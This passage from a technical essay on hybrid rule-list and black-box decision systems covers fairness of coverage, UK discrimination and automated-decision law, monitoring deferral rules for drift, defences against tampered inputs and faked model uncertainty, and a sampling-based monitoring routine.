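Equalising a feature of the process can also make outcomes less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked 600 people to classify photographs, biographies or voice recordings with the help of lists of plausible answers. Equalising how often the lists contained the right answer (their "coverage") across groups required longer lists for the group that was harder to classify, and longer lists are less helpful. In all three tasks, the equalised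 lists produced more unequal benefits than ordinary lists did. For photographs of older people, ordinary lists raised the odds of a correct answer by 8%, while the equalised lists lowered them by 9%, although neither change was statistically significant. The experiments did not involve hybrids, but they are a reason not to assume that a fairer procedure leads to fairer results.

Some differences in coverage are also hard to call unfair. Suppose a system may approve applications but not reject them, and 60% of one group and 30% of another are eligible. If the rules approve 80% of eligible people in each group and nobody else, coverage is 48% and 24%, a disparity of 24 percentage points, although every eligible person has the same chance of automatic approval. Comparing coverage among eligible people only makes more sense for such a system. *Knowing When to Defer* defends its differences between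 age groups on similar grounds, arguing that the system does not defer any group more than the difficulty of that group's cases warrants.

The difficulty of a case does not always justify withholding a transparent decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that past discrimination can leave some loan applicants with thin or noisy credit histories, which make a model less certain about them. A model may also be badly calibrated for one group. The institution can address both problems by collecting better data or fixing the model.

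The best argument for wider coverage is that accuracy on average does not help a person whose file contains a mistake. If a readable rule refuses her a loan because of a debt she has already repaid, she can see that the debt mattered and ask for a correction, but she may never find this out if a black box refuses her. This is a good reason to extend coverage wherever a readable rule is about as accurate for the group as the black box. Where the rule is much less accurate, more people will get wrong decisions, and many will not have the time or money to contest them even though they can see the reasons.

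An institution could therefore accept the same loss of accuracy in exchange for transparency for every group, instead of requiring the same coverage. If it accepts rules up to four percentage points less accurate than the black box for people over 30, it should search for rules that meet this standard for younger people too. Any remaining disparity would then be due to a lack of good rules for younger people, rather than to ending the search once enough older people were covered. It is still unknown whether more coverage helps disadvantaged groups understand decisions about them, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues propose user studies to find out.

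### Discrimination and the right to reasons in UK law

Some systems hide uncertain predictions and leave those cases to a person's unaided judgement. Sargeant and colleagues argue that, under UK law, a neutral confidence threshold in such a system can amount to indirect discrimination if it sends more people from a protected group into a slower and less consistent process. The institution would have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which is difficult if it has not considered alternatives such as recalibrating the model, using separate thresholds for each group, or showing the prediction with a warning.

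They think direct discrimination, which the law almost never allows an institution to justify, is unlikely because a model's uncertainty is not a close enough proxy for a protected characteristic. That reasoning might not apply to a rule list that names sex, as three of the four employment models do. A claimant would still have to show that having the black box decide their case is less favourable treatment.

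The duty to explain also depends on who decides. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits fully automated decisions with significant effects, but people must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The right to meaningful information about the logic now applies only to these decisions. If a hybrid defers cases to staff who are meaningfully involved, the people whose cases are deferred have neither a readable rule nor a legal right to learn the logic. An institution could exploit this by deferring awkward cases to a nominal reviewer. If deferred cases go to a black box with no human involvement, the right applies to them too, but the institution may struggle to give a useful explanation.

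Public authorities have a further duty to consider equality before and after they introduce a system. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the ruling did not require proof that it was. By the same logic, a public body that plans to use a hybrid would be wise to measure coverage and accuracy for each group before using it to make any decisions.

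## Checking that the deferral rule still holds after deployment

Coverage and accuracy measured before launch reflect only the cases the system has at that time. An error limit certified on held-out data applies only while new cases come from the same population. After launch, the population or the recipient of deferred cases may change, confidence scores may stop tracking mistakes, and someone may tamper with the system.

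### When the population changes

Stable coverage is not evidence that a rule still works. For example, the first COMPAS rule matches anyone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, so it would cover the same people even if twice as many of them re-offended.

A rule's error rate can rise because the mix of people changes. Suppose a rule is wrong on 4% of people aged 30 to 44 and 1% of older people. If a third of the people it covers are in the younger group, its error rate is 2%. If that share rises to four fifths, the error rate becomes 3.4%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. The institution can predict this increase from old records by counting each younger person 2.4 times (0.8 ÷ 0.333) and each older person 0.3 times (0.2 ÷ 0.667). But if the error rate among younger people doubles to 8%, reweighting the old records this way cannot reveal it, because they contain only the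 old outcomes.

Even the first kind of change, covariate shift, is hard to handle with a guarantee. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) set a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage in 1,024 synthetic settings with a changed population. Thresholds chosen by treating estimates as exact clearly broke these requirements in 662 settings. Their own method never broke them, but it certified a threshold in 583 settings when it was given the exact weights and in only eight when it had to estimate them. When they moved from one collection of reading questions to another based on news stories, the method certified no threshold. An institution whose population has changed should therefore expect to collect new outcomes.

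Open-ended conditions can also match cases that the model should defer. "Aged 30 or over" matches a man of 90, even if the training data included nobody over 70, and it matches someone whose age was mistyped as 130. "No prior crimes" matches a person whose record failed to load if the software stores a missing count as zero. A developer can limit each condition to the range seen in training, such as 30 to 70, and defer cases with missing values. This reduces coverage only slightly, but it does not catch unusual combinations of ordinary values.

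Confidence thresholds can fail on unfamiliar cases too. In *VX-One* (2026), a paper on network security, overconfident models deferred almost none of the attacks from families left out of training and classified most of them as harmless. No single threshold between 0.05 and 0.99 worked across models. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns that a threshold that normally works well may stop reflecting what the model can answer reliably when evidence is missing.

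The most detailed evidence on gradual change comes from Android malware detection. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score over 30 months. Each month, they retrained the classifiers on 400 newly labelled apps and reset each threshold using the previous six months' scores, aiming to defer 400 apps a month, or 11.7% on average. The ranking score in the table is the AUROC for telling mistakes from correct predictions, where 0.5 is no better than random.

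| Classifier and confidence score | Share deferred | Change in F1 per month | Ranking score, first and last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 9.9% | −1.2 points | 0.72, 0.65 |
| Random forest | 10.9% | −0.8 points | 0.72, 0.64 |
| HCC, standard confidence | 10.2% | −1.0 points | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, alternative score | 16.2% | −1.0 points | 0.62, 0.48 |
| CADE, standard confidence | 23.6% | −0.8 points | 0.54, 0.59 |

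Over the 30 months, DeepDrebin's F1 fell by more than a point a month and its confidence scores became less useful for identifying mistakes. Someone monitoring only the workload would have missed this, because the gap between its deferral rate and the target hardly changed. The two HCC rows use the same predictions, so the choice of confidence score alone determined whether the ranking by confidence lasted. In all 16 combinations, fewer than a third of a month's mistakes were among the 400 least confident predictions.

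Deferral lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 scores because it held back correctly detected malware faster than it removed mistakes. The whole system may not have got worse, since analysts might have classified the deferred apps correctly. Malware is also a harsh test because its authors keep changing it to avoid detection. On three older collections, F1 mostly held steady or rose. But on one of them, DeepDrebin's ranking score fell from 0.76 to 0.46 while its F1 rose, so a rising F1 does not show that a deferral rule still works.

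A change in the inputs is the earliest warning sign. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares the old and new values of every feature and combines the differences into one score. It uses this score, along with measures of reliability, to decide whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it, do both or do nothing. For a numeric feature such as age, it calculates the share of people below each value in the old and new data, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the old cases and 55% of the new ones are under 35, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. This score can detect a new mix of people but not a change in how the same kind of people behave. The experiments also relied on having each year's outcomes immediately, but a prediction of re-offending within two years takes two years to check.

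### When the recipient changes

A rule can also become a poor choice without becoming less accurate. In the earlier example of a rule search, a rule that decides 10% of cases has to come within four percentage points of the black box's accuracy on them. A rule that is wrong on 9% of those cases qualifies if the black box is wrong on 6%, because the gap is three points. If a new black box is wrong on 4%, the gap grows to five points and the rule no longer qualifies, although its error rate is still 9%.

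Tracking the rule's mistakes would never reveal this. The institution has to run the new model on cases that the rules cover, compare the model's and the rules' decisions with the known outcomes, and rerun the rule search if the differences are large. A weaker recipient is also a reason to rerun the search, because rules that the search rejected may now outperform the recipient.

The accuracy of the people who receive deferred cases can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral rule based on their average accuracy would send them too few cases early on and too many later.

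Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that accounts for how far the person is into a work session and for their recent results. They tested it with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators labelling everyday photographs. The new rule was right on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% of images for the three annotators, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points), though the last could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

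Most of the gain on the photographs came from knowing when in a session people tend to tire. Withholding all feedback about their answers reduced the gain by at most 0.4 points, though feedback became more useful when an annotator had an unexpected bad spell. A simpler version, with a separate deferral score for each position in the session, did about as well. An institution could probably get much of the benefit by recording accuracy for each hour of a shift, as long as the pattern repeats. Such records could also be used to monitor individual workers, and Mou and colleagues recommend using them only for deferral.

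A system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer also stops collecting data on her performance, so it cannot detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to her to check. Dang and colleagues similarly choose recipients at random some of the time. Most learning-to-defer methods do not do this. For example, Montreuil and colleagues note that their analysis of separate outputs for each recipient assumes a fixed population and leaves out changes in how experts behave.

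### What limits a confidence threshold

Even without any change in the population or the recipient, a confidence threshold may choose cases poorly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts all of a model's correct predictions before any of its mistakes. If a model is right on 80% of cases, the ideal system could decide 80% of them without a mistake. At 90% coverage it would have to accept some mistakes, and its accuracy would be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. They attribute the gap between real and ideal systems to five causes:

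- **Noise.** People with identical records have different outcomes, as in the Texas employment data.
- **A limited model.** The model is too simple to capture the pattern. A short rule list accepts this limit in exchange for being readable.
- **Poor ranking.** Some mistakes have higher confidence than some correct predictions.
- **Small samples.** The developer estimates the threshold and its accuracy from too few cases.
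- **Practical problems.** Training was imperfect, or the population has changed.

Recalibration, the usual remedy for bad confidence scores, does little to fix a poor ranking of cases. Suppose a model gives three cases confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and only the second is wrong. Recalibration might lower these to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would then keep one case instead of three. But the mistake still ranks second, so any threshold low enough to keep the third case also keeps the mistake. In tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, a standard recalibration method made confidence much more accurate but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because it reordered the cases.

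*VX-One* recommends recalibrating overconfident models on current data instead of moving the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot's argument implies that this would help only if it changed how the cases rank by confidence, since rescaling the scores without reordering them has the same effect as moving the threshold.

A rule list cannot rank the people within a rule, but measuring each rule's accuracy again on new cases can change how the rules rank against each other. If rule 2 drops from 95% to 85% accuracy while rule 5 stays at 90%, the developer can defer the cases that rule 2 decides and keep rule 5. If the mistakes are concentrated among some of the people rule 2 covers, the developer may be able to split the rule, defer those people, and keep deciding the others.

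Changes in the population make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap grew with the distortion, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". A rising error rate among the most confident cases signals this problem, and measuring it requires labelled examples. In the malware tests, one classifier got 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions wrong, a higher error rate than it had over all predictions.

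### Inputs altered to change who decides

Someone who benefits when a particular recipient decides a case may alter the case's inputs so that the system sends it to that recipient. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) developed a defence called SARD, which trains the deferral rule with a penalty for scores that change a lot when the input changes slightly. This makes small alterations less likely to redirect a case.

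The table compares SARD with standard deferral rules on three tasks. Higher numbers are better except for house prices, where the figure is the average size of the error.

| Task | Standard, normal inputs | Standard, altered inputs | SARD, normal inputs | SARD, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, any wrong recipient | 72.8% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| Photographs, weakest expert | 72.8% | 13.4% | 67.0% | 64.8% |
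| House prices, any wrong recipient | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Finding objects, any wrong recipient | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |

On house prices and object detection, SARD barely reduced performance on unaltered inputs. On the photographs, it lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 5.8 points. By these figures, SARD improves average accuracy on the photographs only if more than about 15% of them are altered to send them to any wrong recipient, or about 10% if they are altered to send them to the weakest expert. An institution might still want SARD at lower rates, because the altered cases could be the ones where a mistake does the most damage. The tests used specialised models or simulated experts as recipients, and SARD protects only against small changes to the input.

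Like the surrogate losses, SARD does not work with a rule list. The best defence for a rule list is to verify the inputs its rules use, especially for cases close to a threshold. An unusually high number of cases just inside a favourable threshold is a warning sign. If 200 applicants fall close to the threshold and normally half are on each side, chance would put between 86 and 114 on the favourable side 95% of the time. A count of 130 would justify checking those applicants' documents.

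### Operators who feign uncertainty

The operator may also tamper with the deferral rule. Instead of refusing unwanted customers outright, a lender could have its system report false uncertainty about them and send them to a slow, demanding review. The system's predictions could stay accurate, so an accuracy audit would not detect the tampering.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, propose checking the confidence scores instead. If a model claims to be 60% sure about a group of cases but is right on 90% of them, its stated uncertainty is false. The audit runs as follows:

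1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
2. The operator commits to one model, so that it cannot substitute another during the audit.
3. The operator proves that the confidence scores for the reference cases came from that model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.
4. The program sorts the cases into bands by confidence and checks the gap between confidence and accuracy in every band. The auditor learns only whether all the gaps are within a set tolerance.

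The researchers tested the audit on models that they had made falsely uncertain about one group. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Data | People affected | Accuracy before and after | Average gap before and after | Gap in the affected band | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income (Adult) | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 seconds |
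| Age from photographs | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 seconds |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the gap in the affected band was large. The average gap is less useful, because an increase of one or two points could easily have a harmless cause. An audit with 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes for the credit model and nearly four days for the photographs.

The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the affected group. Among 1,000 random credit cases, only about 22 would belong to it, so an auditor should add more people from groups that an operator might want to avoid. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed people in the affected group from the reference data. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models built in good faith are often poorly calibrated.

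An operator cannot fake uncertainty when the system defers only the cases that no rule matches, because anyone who can read the rules can see whom they leave out. The operator could still choose rules that exclude a group. Measuring coverage for each group would show this, and an auditor could then search for a rule that is accurate enough for the people left out.

### A monitoring routine

An institution can check whether its rules still work by sending a random sample of the cases they cover to people who decide them without seeing the rules' answers, much as Canada's immigration department does with its approvals. The sample has to be random because, as Herzog and colleagues point out, the least confident cases, which many organisations already review, are not representative enough to estimate performance on the accepted ones.

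Suppose an institution accepts a 2% error rate for a rule and wants to notice if it rises to 5%. It checks n cases and raises an alarm if it finds at least k mistakes. For an error rate p, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

For each sample size, the table uses an alarm level that keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less.

| Cases checked | Mistakes that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 2% error | Chance of an alarm at 5% error |
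|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.1% | 56% |
| 200 | 8 | 4.9% | 79% |
| 300 | 11 | 4.1% | 89% |

A sample of 100 would miss the rise almost half the time, so 300 is a sensible minimum. The institution should check 300 cases for each rule, because a sample from the whole list would contain few cases from the rarer rules. With 20 rules, that is 6,000 cases a quarter, or 500 hours at five minutes each. Over 60 working days, it is 100 cases a day, or 1.25% of the 8,000 that the system in the earlier example decides by rule each day. If a rule matches only ten cases a day, the institution would have to check half of them and might as well defer them all.

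With 20 rules, there is also a 57% chance of at least one false alarm each quarter, even if every rule's error rate is still 2%. The institution should therefore respond to an alarm by first drawing a second sample of 300. If it withdraws a rule only when both samples contain at least 11 mistakes, the chance of wrongly withdrawing any of the 20 falls to about 3%. A rule whose error rate has risen to 5% would be withdrawn 79% of the time, and the next quarter's check would probably catch it if it were missed.

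These figures hold only if the reviewers are always right. If they are wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the rule, they will disagree with it on 11.6% of cases when its error rate is 2% and on 14.0% when it is 5%. Telling the two error rates apart as reliably then takes about 1,600 cases instead of 300. Having a second person carefully check the 35 or so disagreements among the 300 takes less work. Where the true outcome becomes known later, as with re-offending, the institution should record that too. For refused loans, this would mean lending to some of the applicants anyway.

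The institution can use the same sample to test a new recipient. It runs the new opaque model on the sampled cases, or compares the reviewers' answers with the checked ones, to see whether the rule is still within the accepted margin. The institution can also calculate coverage for each demographic group every month, because this doesn't require outcomes. For a group of 500 people with 60% coverage, chance can move the figure by about four percentage points in either direction.

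The institution should set the conditions for acting before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend a particular rule. They could be:

1. **Withdraw the rule** if two samples in a row contain at least 11 mistakes in 300.
2. **Suspend it immediately** if the source or definition of one of its inputs changes, and check a new sample before using it again.
3. **Rerun the rule search** if a new recipient beats the rule by more than the accepted margin.
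4. **Investigate** if a group's coverage changes by more than chance would explain, or if cases bunch at a threshold.

To withdraw a rule, the developer should change its result to "defer" and leave it where it is in the list. Deleting it would let later rules decide some of its cases. In the earlier example, ten of the 30 cases that rule B decided also matched rule A, so deleting B would send those ten to A instead of to the recipient.

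Whoever receives the withdrawn rule's cases also has to be ready for them. If the rule decided 10% of a daily caseload of 10,000, staff who already review 2,000 cases a day would receive another 1,000, or about 83 more hours of work. An opaque model could take the extra cases immediately, but one trained with extra weight on the deferred cases may do poorly on cases the rules used to decide. The institution can check this on the 600 cases it has just sampled. The rule should pass the original certification again before it returns, using only cases from after the change.
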